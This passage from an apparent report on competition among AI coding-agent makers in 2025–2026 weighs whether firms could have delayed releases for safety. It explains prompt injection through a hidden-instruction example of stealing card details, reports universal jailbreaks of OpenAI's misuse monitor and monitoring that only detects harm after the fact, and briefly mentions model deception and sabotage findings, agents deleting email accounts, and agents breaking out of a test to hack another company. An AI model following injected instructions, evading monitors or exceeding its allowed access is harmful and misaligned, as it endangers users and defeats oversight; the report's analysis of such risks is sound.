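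OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of its models and their output, but it has not said what they are. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

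OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to it. Clubic stresses that nothing confirms either theory. The new protections may have been enough on their own, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing the terms.

OpenAI's policy was therefore to withhold its best model from one of its largest customers for about three months, starting with Astra's first release in early September. Safety was one of its stated reasons, but the main one was distrust of a particular owner, so this is weak evidence about whether a developer would give up sales for safety. The restriction was also incomplete, since programmers could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

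### Whether a startup could have waited

Neither Cursor nor Windsurf is known to have delayed an agent because it might be unsafe. Whether they could have survived such a delay depends mostly on how quickly customers would have left.

Founders and investors who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 described a land grab, in which each startup had less and less time to win enough users to become the standard tool. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all announced new coding products the month before. A startup that held back its agent that summer would have been asking customers to pay for an editor while its suppliers offered them a tool that did the whole task. Founders and investors benefit from a sense of urgency because it helps them raise money, but the number of launches that spring supports their account.

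Money would have been less of a problem. Cursor raised $900 million in May 2025, when its run-rate was approaching $500 million. If its gross margin was already minus 20 percent, serving customers cost it about $100 million a year more than they paid. It still had far fewer than the 245 employees it would have in December, so it could have covered that loss and its salaries for several years. Delaying the agent would also have reduced the loss, because agents used the most computing power. Investors might have refused to put in more money at a higher valuation, but Cursor would not have needed it soon.

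GitHub Copilot is some evidence that customers would have tolerated a wait. It earned more than $500 million in 2024, even though it could not coordinate changes across several files until late that year. But few competitors had good agents in 2024, and Microsoft could sell Copilot to companies that already bought its other software. Cursor had neither advantage by the summer of 2025. Large corporate customers might have been more patient, but they became most of Cursor's business only later.

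Windsurf lost most of its direct supply of Claude for about six weeks. Judging by the revenue Cognition reported in July, Windsurf kept at least some of its customers. It lost its independence that month, but mainly because OpenAI's purchase collapsed and Google hired its leaders. The episode is only a rough test of how a company would fare without an agent for a year, which would be a much greater handicap than a few weeks without the best model.

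Cursor could probably have delayed its agent for a few months in 2025 and remained a large company. A delay of a year would have been much riskier, because by early 2026 customers in this market were buying coding agents. Cursor could also have been more careful without delaying the agent. According to Lekhi and Nguyen, the agent asked for approval before it changed code or ran a command, unless users turned on a setting that let it run without asking. Cursor could have left that setting out for a while and lost only the customers who cared most about speed.

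A longer delay would have had little effect on safety, because Cursor did not control the models that made its agent capable, and programmers who wanted an agent could have bought Claude Code the same day. The suppliers had more influence, since no startup could offer a model that Anthropic or OpenAI withheld altogether.

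## OpenAI's Codex: catching up with a rival

Before it sold Codex, OpenAI had delayed another agent, Operator, over a security problem. Operator used a web browser to run errands such as booking a restaurant table. In October 2024 Anthropic released a similar feature, computer use, which let Claude read a screen and act on it. OpenAI released Operator to customers on 23 January 2025.

### Operator's delay

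The Information, a technology news site, reported in early January 2025 that OpenAI had delayed Operator because of prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024). In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. The harness puts the page's text into the same prompt as the user's request, so the model may follow the wrong instructions. Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* repeats The Information's example, in which an agent shopping for its user lands on a malicious site with hidden instructions to log into the user's email and steal credit card details.

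Anthropic knew about this danger when it released computer use, and advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Landymore writes that some OpenAI employees thought this was too relaxed. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said his company would have received "tons of hate" for a similar release. He was talking about a competitor, but he may have been right that people would have judged OpenAI more harshly.

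The length of the delay is unclear. Operator came out three months after computer use, but Bloomberg had reported in November that OpenAI planned to release it in January, and OpenAI did. Either OpenAI had already allowed time for security work by November, or the delay lasted a few weeks at most.

The delay probably cost OpenAI little, though neither The Decoder nor Landymore gives a figure. OpenAI first offered Operator only to subscribers paying $200 a month, so a release in December would have brought in little extra money. It did lose the credit for being first. Willison (2025) remarked in *Introducing Operator* that the product looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration. But Operator was not a coding agent, and Claude Code came out only a month later, so the delay can't explain much of Anthropic's later lead in coding.

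The extra time did not solve the problem either. At launch, OpenAI warned that defending against new attacks "remains an ongoing challenge" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, two months after releasing Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI said that some of these attacks would probably persist (Nolan, 2025). Waiting for a reliable defence would have delayed the launch by at least another year.

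Codex went through a similar change. When OpenAI first ran the coding agent on its own servers, it gave the agent no internet access, partly to prevent prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, reports that users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves, since an agent without internet access can't download a software package that its user forgot to install. OpenAI responded to these requests, without a competitor having to force the decision, by letting users turn on access for each project while keeping it off by default.

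### Two release calendars

The table sets OpenAI's main agent releases beside Anthropic's. It includes general-purpose models that the companies also sold for coding.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | Computer use |
| January 2025 | Operator | – |
| February 2025 | – | Claude Code (research preview) |
| Spring 2025 | Codex | Claude Code (general release), Claude 4 |
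| October 2025 | Atlas browser | Claude Code on the web |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Price cut on a Claude model |
| January 2026 | – | Claude Cowork |
| 2 February 2026 | Codex desktop app | – |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | New Claude model, one week earlier |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work | Higher limits for Claude Code |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |

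Anthropic was usually first with a new type of product, and OpenAI followed a few weeks to six months later. OpenAI's Codex desktop app appeared within weeks of Claude Cowork and, like Cowork, was meant to attract people who don't program, according to *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026). ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks and a closer equivalent of Cowork, did not appear until July.

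New models often came out close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it said could handle long tasks with less user input, on 23 April, a week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The timing alone is weak evidence that either company was reacting to the other. If two developers each released a major model every two months on random dates, about a quarter of the releases would fall within a week of one of the rival's, and there would be about a one-in-four chance of both releasing on the same working day at least once in two years.

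As more companies develop models, more of their releases coincide by chance. GPT-5.6 came out on the same Thursday in July as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* suggests that companies no longer fully controlled their release dates. Its columnist wrote that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

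### The same-day launch of February 2026

The timing of the 5 February launches is harder to attribute to coincidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026).

The two companies had been provoking each other all week, as Tech Brew (2026) recounts. On Monday OpenAI released the Codex desktop app. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher from Anthropic, to lead OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities. On Wednesday Anthropic released Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" and complained that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Super Bowl ad promoted Codex instead of ChatGPT, which had far more users.

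OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* states that OpenAI timed its announcement for the same moment as Anthropic's. This may well be true, but the article gets the day of the week wrong, and only an internal message or a witness could confirm the claim. On Monday OpenAI was still recommending the older GPT-5.2-Codex to users of its new app. That is consistent both with a launch brought forward at short notice and with ordinary secrecy about a launch planned for Thursday all along.

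It is unknown whether either company moved its launch date. If OpenAI did, the change was probably small, because the safety document it published that day already contained test results from two outside companies and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. The model must therefore have been close to finished for some time. Releasing a finished model a few days early is much less dangerous than skipping a month of tests.

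### Why OpenAI wanted to catch up

There is better evidence that OpenAI reorganised its business around the competition with Anthropic. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's leaders told staff to abandon "side quests" in favour of coding agents and business tools, and that their main concern at the time was Anthropic. One of the side quests was the video generator Sora. A month earlier, OpenAI had promoted Codex by saying that four engineers had used it to build Sora's Android app in 28 days.

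This account is second-hand and gives no figures for how many people or chips OpenAI moved. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, played down the idea that pressure from above had changed his team's work. In an interview for *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026), he was asked about a "Code Red", an internal emergency that OpenAI had declared. He replied that Codex had a very small team that had been "saying no to a lot of things from the get-go". Both accounts can be true, since a team that already works only on coding has no side projects to give up.

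OpenAI also seems to have given its customers more for their money. In *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?* (2026), the journalist Albergotti reports that he quickly used up his allowance when building software with Claude Code on a $20 monthly subscription. He could work much longer on Codex, and continuing past the limit cost less. He suggests that a company might give up revenue now to have more customers later. Albergotti is only one user and says he isn't a programmer, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) also describes the lack of restrictions as a big win for Codex. Anthropic's shortage of computing power that spring may explain part of the difference.

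Competition also came from people with far fewer resources, such as Peter Steinberger, an independent developer who used Codex to build OpenClaw, a free harness that can turn any suitable model into a personal agent. It became hugely popular in early 2026 even though security researchers found serious vulnerabilities in it. Some users reported prompt injection attacks that exposed their data, and others said the agent had deleted email accounts. OpenAI hired Steinberger, and Sottiaux told Kahn that the company wanted to offer something similar with better safeguards. He called OpenClaw "a glimpse of the future" but said that not everyone should run it unchecked. Because OpenClaw was already available, a large developer could not have kept such an agent from the public by delaying its own for safety reasons.

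### Counting Codex's users

All the figures for Codex's growth come from OpenAI or its staff. They don't all measure the same thing, so they don't form a single series.

| Date in 2026 | Users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | over 1 million | Developers who used Codex in the past month |
| February | under 1 million | Weekly Codex users |
| Early March | over 1.6 million | Weekly Codex users |
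| 2 June | over 5 million | Weekly Codex users |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work combined |
| About 13 July | 7 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work combined |
| 16 July | over 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work combined |
| Later in July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work combined |

The number of weekly Codex users in February is uncertain. In March OpenAI said that weekly users had more than tripled since the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which implies about 500,000 before the release. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) says that the June figure was more than six times the number at the launch of the desktop app, which implies about 800,000 at the launch. The model and the app came out three days apart, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile. By either estimate, Codex grew very quickly between February and June.

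In the month after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, the number of Codex users roughly tripled and the amount of text it processed grew fivefold, so the average user was also doing more with it. OpenAI had released a better model and an easier app in the same week, and had advertised Codex during the Super Bowl, so these numbers don't show how much of the growth was due to the model.

July's figures are much harder to interpret. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and moved Codex into the main ChatGPT desktop app. It then began to report one total for Codex and ChatGPT Work. A Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), objects that OpenAI did not explain what "active" meant or how many of these people had only tried a new feature inside ChatGPT. NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900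 million. If one in 180 of them had tried ChatGPT Work, that would account for the whole increase from 5 to 10 million.

To encourage more use, OpenAI also suspended its five-hour usage limit for paying customers when Codex reached 6 million users, and it reset their allowance at each further million. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice the previous peak, and engineers had to make the models run more efficiently to keep up, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

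Within hours of OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent and extended a promotional price for its Fable 5 model, 董 reports. The speed of the response suggests that Anthropic was worried about losing customers, although it could have planned the offer earlier. These user counts don't show how many customers switched, because many programmers use both products.

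### What OpenAI restricted in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI intended GPT-5.3-Codex to put it ahead in coding. It was also the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rated the Operator agent's cybersecurity risk "Low".

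A model counts as High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or by finding and exploiting useful security flaws without help. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

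GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did about as well as its predecessor on the other two tests. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High was therefore cautious, and it committed the company to extra safeguards.

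Paying ChatGPT users could write and test software with the model from the first day, but OpenAI held back full access through its API, the direct connection that lets customers build a model into their own products and run it at scale, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. An automatic monitor checked for dangerous requests and could send some of them to a less capable model. People who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

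The number of Codex users tripled within a month despite these restrictions. OpenAI may have lost some API sales, since developers who needed a model for their own products could buy one from Anthropic. But by holding back part of the product, OpenAI was able to launch on the same day as its rival and avoid most of the harm a delay would have done.

OpenAI knew at launch that the safeguards had weaknesses. Testers it had hired spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the monitor that work on many different dangerous requests. They found six that worked on every example the testers were given. OpenAI decided that these did not justify postponing the launch and said it would fix them. The British government's AI Security Institute developed its own jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests,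 with up to 200 attempts allowed for each.

OpenAI argued that the monitor was only one layer of protection. Someone who got past it would still face a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and the company could investigate and ban suspicious accounts. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who needs weeks of access, but less reassuring for one who needs a single answer. OpenAI describes the safeguards as the result of months of work, but the testers had found holes in them by January, and OpenAI chose to repair them while customers were using the model.

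### The complaint under California law

Most of the safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The public dispute was about safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had neglected these safeguards, which the group said OpenAI's framework required for any model rated High in cybersecurity.

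This could make the launch illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that violations can cost millions of dollars. The law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the requirements were so low.

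OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the safety document it published with the model, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the disputed safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

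OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense. A model that hacks well but loses track of its work after an hour would struggle to sabotage a research project without anyone noticing. The company also had some evidence that the model was well behaved, having monitored its employees' use of Codex for five months and seen little sign of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, likewise found low but nonzero rates of it. But Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when instructed to attempt it.

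The claim about autonomy is weaker. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same document, it credits the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks and reports that the US government's AI testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project made a similar objection, noting that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

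OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule this out, but when it couldn't properly measure the model's autonomy, it assumed that the model had too little to matter. The second assumption meant OpenAI didn't have to prove that its internal safeguards were adequate, and it conceded that they would not have met that standard. Its monitoring checked the model's actions only after they happened, so it could detect harm but not prevent it.

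Competition might explain this choice, since building better monitoring could have taken months while Anthropic sold Opus 4.6, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left the framework unchanged. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the disputed sentence before the launch. SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks, and this revision would probably have taken days. OpenAI may have noticed the problem too late to fix it without delaying the launch, or it may have believed that a note in the safety document was enough.

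The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen the law, SB 53. The company was also rewriting its own safety rules after some of its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, an incident that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover.

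## Google and Microsoft: large companies that entered late

Cursor and Anthropic relied on investors' money in 2025, so a long delay might have threatened either company. Google earned large profits from advertising, and Microsoft from office software and cloud computing. They were among the companies best able to hold back a coding agent for a year, but by 2026 both were hurrying to catch up.

### Google's agents

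Google had a working coding agent early but was late to have a popular one. In December 2024, two months before Claude Code came out, it showed Jules, which works on a copy of the customer's code on Google's servers. Only selected testers could use Jules until a public trial began in May 2025.

| Date | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | GitHub Copilot |
| December 2024 | Jules (selected testers) | – |
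| February 2025 | – | Copilot's agent mode (preview) |
| May 2025 | Jules (public trial) | Copilot agent on GitHub's servers |
| June 2025 | Gemini CLI | – |
| October 2025 | – | Agent HQ |
| November 2025 | Antigravity | – |
| May 2026 | Antigravity 2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash | – |
| June 2026 | – | Usage billing for Copilot, own coding model |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity | – |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | – |

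Like Claude Code, Gemini CLI runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands). Antigravity began as an AI code editor built around agents. Varun Mohan, whom Google hired from Windsurf four months before the launch, leads Antigravity. Schneider (2026) interviewed him for Google's blog in *How agents are reshaping software engineering*. Antigravity 2.0, a separate desktop application, can coordinate several agents at once. The journalist 許 describes Google's example, in which one agent programs a website while another produces the brand's artwork, and also reports a new $100 monthly plan for developers.

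In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcast Hard Fork that the company was "a bit behind" in agentic coding (transcript, *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). He said Google's models were good at producing a web page from a single request but behind on long tasks in complicated programs. Customers who pay by use pay the most for those long tasks.

Pichai said Google was behind because it had lacked a product that programmers used every day. Anthropic could learn where its models failed from the way people used Claude Code, and perhaps Cursor. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* calls this a feedback loop, since a better model attracts more programmers, whose work helps improve the next one. Pichai said Google was trying to start its own loop with its employees, whose use of Antigravity was doubling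 every week. Use would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks at that rate, so he can only have been describing a short period.

Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026), based on interviews with current and former staff, reported in April that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind and were trying to unite some of the company's separate coding projects.

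Around the same time, Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved, and Google formed the team partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* adds that Google put more emphasis on models for internal use, which it had to train on its own code.

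The team did not close the gap quickly. Within months, Google was reorganising the team and changing how it trained its models (Woo, *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*). In July, Pichai told investors that Google would need a larger model, Gemini 4, to compete at the next frontier. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to release in June, was still delayed (Search Engine Journal, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*, 2026).

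Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, reached Antigravity on 15 October (Schoon, *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*, 2026). Carbon, which Google designed for longer reasoning and repeated checking, went on general sale on 10 November. Google released it with a preview of "/swarm", a command that divides one request among several agents, so that some design and build the software while others test it. Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a group of agents made a 3D browser game.

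Google sold Carbon at half price until the end of November, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An agent run of a hundred steps with 5.95 million input tokens would cost $11.90 at that rate and $23.80 from December, excluding output and any discount for reused computation. A swarm involves many such runs, so the temporary discount gave customers a strong reason to try one.

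In July, Google still ranked behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents. Its position after Gemini 4 is harder to establish. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) claims "frontier performance" in cybersecurity and long tasks, but Google is describing its own product. Claude Code reached 65.5 percent among coding agents in a 2026 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, according to ilSoftware.it's *Visual Studio Code perde terreno*. The survey probably came too early to include Gemini 4 users, and by the end of November Carbon had been on general sale for only three weeks.

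### How Copilot lost its lead

Microsoft started with nearly the whole market. GitHub Copilot earned more than $500 million in 2024, according to a Reuters source, and Microsoft counted over 15 million users in April 2025, BNN Bloomberg reported. Microsoft also owned GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, and Visual Studio Code, the free editor that Cursor had copied. It therefore had the daily contact with programmers that Pichai said Google lacked, but it still fell behind. Such contact may be necessary, but a company also needs a leading model to improve with it, and Microsoft relied on other companies for leading models.

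In November 2025 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast showed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, data in which Copilot's market share had fallen from nearly 100 percent to about 25 percent in a year. Nadella replied that Copilot was still on top and that the whole market had grown, according to Telecom Live's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on when he is told*. That growth probably meant Copilot was earning more than in 2024, despite its smaller share. By November 2025 Cursor and Claude Code each had annualized revenue of about $1 billion. If together they held at most the remaining 75 percent, the market was worth at least $2.7 billion a year, and Copilot's quarter at least $670 million.

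Microsoft previewed an agent mode in February 2025, so it was not especially slow to build an agent. In this mode, Copilot chooses which files to change, runs commands and corrects errors inside the editor. Nadella has said that Cursor built a strong agent mode first and that Microsoft matched it (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). Microsoft was unprepared for Anthropic's model, which was good enough for programmers to leave the editor and hand over whole tasks from the terminal. Nadella said the editor "kind of faded away" within about six months.

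He was exaggerating. In the Stack Overflow survey, 70.9 percent of 13,193 respondents still used Visual Studio Code, down from 75.9 percent a year earlier, according to Soha's *Microsoft mất cả thập kỷ đưa VS Code lên đỉnh*. Some programmers now open it mainly to check what an agent has written, which a survey of who uses the program would not show.

Microsoft's managers were more worried in private than Nadella sounded on the podcast. Late in 2025 an executive told an internal meeting that GitHub had to overhaul its products to compete with Cursor and Claude Code. IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026) describes a recording of the meeting that Business Insider obtained. By June 2026 Nadella was calling the change fundamental. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that coding had been a tools business, "and now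 it is the business".

### Selling rivals' models and building cheaper ones

Microsoft responded in part by selling competitors' agents alongside its own. In October 2025 GitHub announced Agent HQ, which lets Codex, Claude, Grok and other agents work on separate copies of the same project. The programmer then compares the results and chooses which changes to keep, according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025). This gives programmers a reason to stay on GitHub whichever model they prefer, but Microsoft has to pay for the models it doesn't own.

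Microsoft had expected its staff's use of Anthropic's technology to cost at least $1 billion a year, according to the French report *Meta et Microsoft limitent l'utilisation par leurs employés de l'IA « Claude »*. It later told employees to use Copilot and OpenAI's models more, and its forecast of that cost fell by over a third. In the cloud and AI division, the monthly limit on AI spending per employee dropped from $100,000 to about $10,000 in most cases, though perhaps few employees reached these limits.

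Microsoft also wanted cheaper models of its own. Frenette (2026) reports in *Microsoft Just Unveiled a New Coding Model* that the company introduced a coding model at its Build conference in June 2026. In July Nadella announced that Microsoft's models were taking over work from OpenAI's and Anthropic's in Copilot, Excel and Outlook. He claimed they beat general-purpose frontier models in many uses while processing a fraction of the tokens. Before the launch, the Wells Fargo analyst Michael Turrin had warned that programmers would ultimately choose the most capable model, so Microsoft needed to offer more than a low price.

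Price has probably mattered more since 1 June, when GitHub replaced Copilot's flat monthly allowance with charges based on use. GitHub's technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff that June was its best month ever, though he gave no figures. GitHub had dozens of major outages in 2026 as agents overloaded it with work, and Microsoft turned to Amazon, its largest cloud competitor, for extra computing power.

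Microsoft could have delayed releasing its own coding model for a year and still had a good agent to sell, because Copilot already offered rivals' models. It would have paid more to its suppliers, but, as with Cursor, the delay would have done little for safety.

### Why profitable companies hurried

The research firm Mordor Intelligence put the whole market for coding tools at $9.3 billion in 2025, about 3 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue and too little to explain the urgency by itself. Analysts quoted in a news summary that 許 compiled in June 2026 pointed to the cloud business. Ken Parmelee of Forrester called coding agents an entry product, which companies will sell cheaply in the hope of selling the same customers computing power and other services. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thought the competition was crucial for cloud demand, relationships with business customers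 and the quality of future models.

Nadella came close to this argument when he said Microsoft would build its own agents for coding, security and office work because all three use so many tokens. But his decisions suggest that Microsoft wanted programmers for more than their cloud spending. Microsoft was short of computing power and gave more of it to its own products and research. Azure, its cloud service, then slightly missed investors' expectations in January 2026. Nadella defended the allocation as a long-term choice. He also said Microsoft was turning away AI startups that wanted to rent chips.

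Pichai himself blamed Google's lag partly on missing data from programmers. If he is right, a company that stays out of the market for six months loses sales and also misses six months of examples of its model's failures, which may make its next model worse. Large profits can't fully replace those examples, although Google can collect some from its own engineers.

Coding agents also speed up AI research. Brin told DeepMind staff in a memo that Google must "urgently bridge the gap" and turn its models into "primary developers". According to Sherwood News' *Google DeepMind builds strike team to catch up to Anthropic models*, the strike team's goal was an AI system that could improve itself. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had not reached that point. He added that any responsible lab approaching it would consult widely, and that developers must then "avoid race conditions".

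A company can speed up its research with a private agent, so the need for outside users' data is a better reason to release one. Investors also add pressure. Turrin said Build was a chance for Microsoft to change the market's view of its AI, and Nadella accepted that shareholders would ask each quarter what he had done for them lately. Google and Microsoft could have waited without risking bankruptcy, but their managers would have had to defend a falling market share every quarter.

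### Restraint or ordinary delay

Little evidence suggests that Google entered late out of caution. It has published a safety framework, and Pichai told Hard Fork that agents can be hacked and that Google did not want to get "ahead of the frontier in a wrong way". However, he was talking about Spark, a general-purpose agent for consumers. Google may have limited Jules to selected testers for five months because of similar concerns, but companies also do this when a product doesn't work well yet.

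When the podcast's hosts asked about Google's position, Pichai cited the missing product and data, not caution, and said that labs' training schedules don't always line up. Luria's explanation was that Anthropic concentrated on coding while its competitors were busy with images and video. In his conference speech that month, *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) described the previous year as "a period of relentless shipping". Google had released one coding product after another, but its models held it back.

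Any harm to Google as a whole from entering late is hard to see. Revenue at its parent company, Alphabet, grew 24 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Google also profits when Anthropic wins customers, because Anthropic buys computing power from it and pays it a fee on some Claude sales. But Google lost programmers who got used to tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, and it lost the data from their work.

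Google deliberately held Carbon back for 13 days. It gave the model to security researchers on 28 October, then released it to everyone else, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Carbon can find and repair security flaws, according to PCQuest's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon arrives with a new approach to AI Coding* (2026), so Google probably wanted defenders to have it first. The delay did Google little harm, because Argon stayed on sale. Customers who wanted something stronger could already buy Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but few were likely to change tools over 13 days.

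## What companies bought, and how easily they switched

A delay much longer than Carbon's would have given customers time to look for another supplier. Whether they would have left depends on how badly they wanted a better agent and how hard it was to switch. The best evidence of demand comes from Anthropic's prospectus, since OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

### How much companies bought

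By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier. According to Financial Express, more than 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million. The $100,000 group included over half of the Fortune 500. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) had already reported a nearly sevenfold increase in large accounts in a year, although it was then counting customers by run-rate, which lets a growing customer qualify sooner.

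Existing customers also spent far more. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. Suppose ten companies each spent $10 on Claude last year. One has since left, and the other nine now spend $100 each. The group's spending has risen from $100 to $900, so retention is 900 percent. Anthropic gave roughly that figure for September 2026, according to The Indian Express. In June, the private-company data provider PitchBook (2026) had estimated between 140 and 170 percent.

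In the example, a tenth of the customers left and the measure was still 900 percent. Anthropic's figure therefore shows that its customers as a group wanted much more of the product, but not how loyal they were. It also covers a whole year, so it gives little information about the slower growth of the last few months.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10 percent. Their share fell from 36 percent in the first quarter to 21 percent in the third. Revenue from the top five rose from about $1.7 billion to about $3.5 billion over that period, while revenue from all other customers rose from about $3 billion to more than $13 billion. The New Republic puts the two largest at about a fifth of revenue and says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, part of Anthropic's demand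 came from programmers using Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and SpaceX and Microsoft could each move many users to another model at once by changing a default setting.

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in those nine months, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would reduce its sales.

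### A few engineers, most of the money

Spending is also very uneven inside each company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* quotes an Anthropic investor who says that revenue from agents follows an "extreme power law", in which a few customers, and a few people within each, account for much of it. The heaviest users are nearly always software engineers. Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, said in June that it was already common for a productive engineer to use $50,000 worth of AI coding tools a year.

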